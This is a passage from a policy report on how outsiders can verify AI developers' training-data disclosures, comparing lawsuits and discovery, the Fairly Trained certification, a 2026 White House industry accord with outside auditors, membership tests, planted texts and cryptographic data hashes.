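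These cases help explain why developers publish so little. The writers who sued Meta relied on its own paper, which had named Books3. Eleven days after they sued, Meta published its account of Llama 2, which named no book collection. Eleven days is too short for the lawsuit alone to explain the change, and OpenAI had already stopped describing its data when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Still, the lawsuit gave other developers a reason to be vague.

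If the fictional developer Pellam Labs could lose as much as Anthropic paid, the expected legal cost of full disclosure would be $60 million instead of $20 million.

### Certifiers

Developers can pay an outside organisation to check how they sourced their training data. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex founded in January 2024 after leaving Stability AI over the company's use of copyrighted work, certifies models trained only on data that is used with permission, owned by the developer or out of copyright. The developer submits a written account of its sources and licences for review and pays a fee based on its revenue.

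Most of the first nine certified companies made music generators. The nine included Bria AI, whose EU training-data summary later received one of the better grades.

A certificate of this kind helps a customer choose between two image generators. It gives no information about a company that never applies, and a developer that scraped the web could not qualify even if it described its data honestly. The certifier also relies on what the applicant chooses to show it. Cursory checks can make matters worse, as when TRUSTe gave badges to untrustworthy websites.

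### The White House Accord

The largest developers have recently promised a different kind of outside audit. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice-president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

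In December, after meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

Nothing public so far establishes that these auditors will examine training data. Their job is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could do that without opening a dataset, by checking who can switch a model off and how the company tests it for dangerous abilities. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for the audit firm EY, treats the Accord as a matter of board oversight of AI. The companies have set a January date for the standards on internal controls, so they will have hired auditors before anyone settles what the auditors must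 check. Those standards could include records of training data. Until they do, the Accord should not count as a promise to verify a training-data summary.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the concern is reasonable because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

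### How the methods compare

The methods differ most in who can start them. Harrow Lane can run a membership test on a model now if the provider reveals its probabilities, but a cryptographic record exists only if the developer decided to keep one.

| Method | Who can start it | Cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership and collection tests | Anyone with enough access to the model | Low, unless the tester trains comparison models | Truth, but only as a hint that a text was used |
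| Planted texts | The owner, before publication | Low, though long traps spoil a book | Truth, for marked works |
| Recitation | Anyone with access to the model | Low | Truth, for heavily copied works |
| Cryptographic records | The developer, before training | Up to 19% more training time in the one large trial | Truth and completeness, and whether the account changed later |
| Discovery | An owner with a legal claim | High for both sides | Truth and completeness, for the data in dispute |
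| Certification | The developer | A modest fee | Completeness, and truth if the certifier sees the records |
| Accord audits | The six companies | Not public | Nothing about training data, as described so far |

Anyone with a web browser can check whether a disclosure exists and is easy to find, and can save a copy to see whether it changes. The expensive methods are worth using only to check whether a disclosure is true and complete. Of these, legal discovery has revealed by far the most about large developers, because a judge can punish a company that hides documents. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents, and it can do so without an injured author suing first.

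Court inspections and published hashes would work better together. An inspector in a court case has to trust that the files on the computer are the ones the developer used. If the developer had published hashes of its data during training, the inspector could check the files against them in minutes. A court could also tell whether a collection had disappeared, as Books1 and Books2 did, because its hash would remain on record after the company deleted the files.
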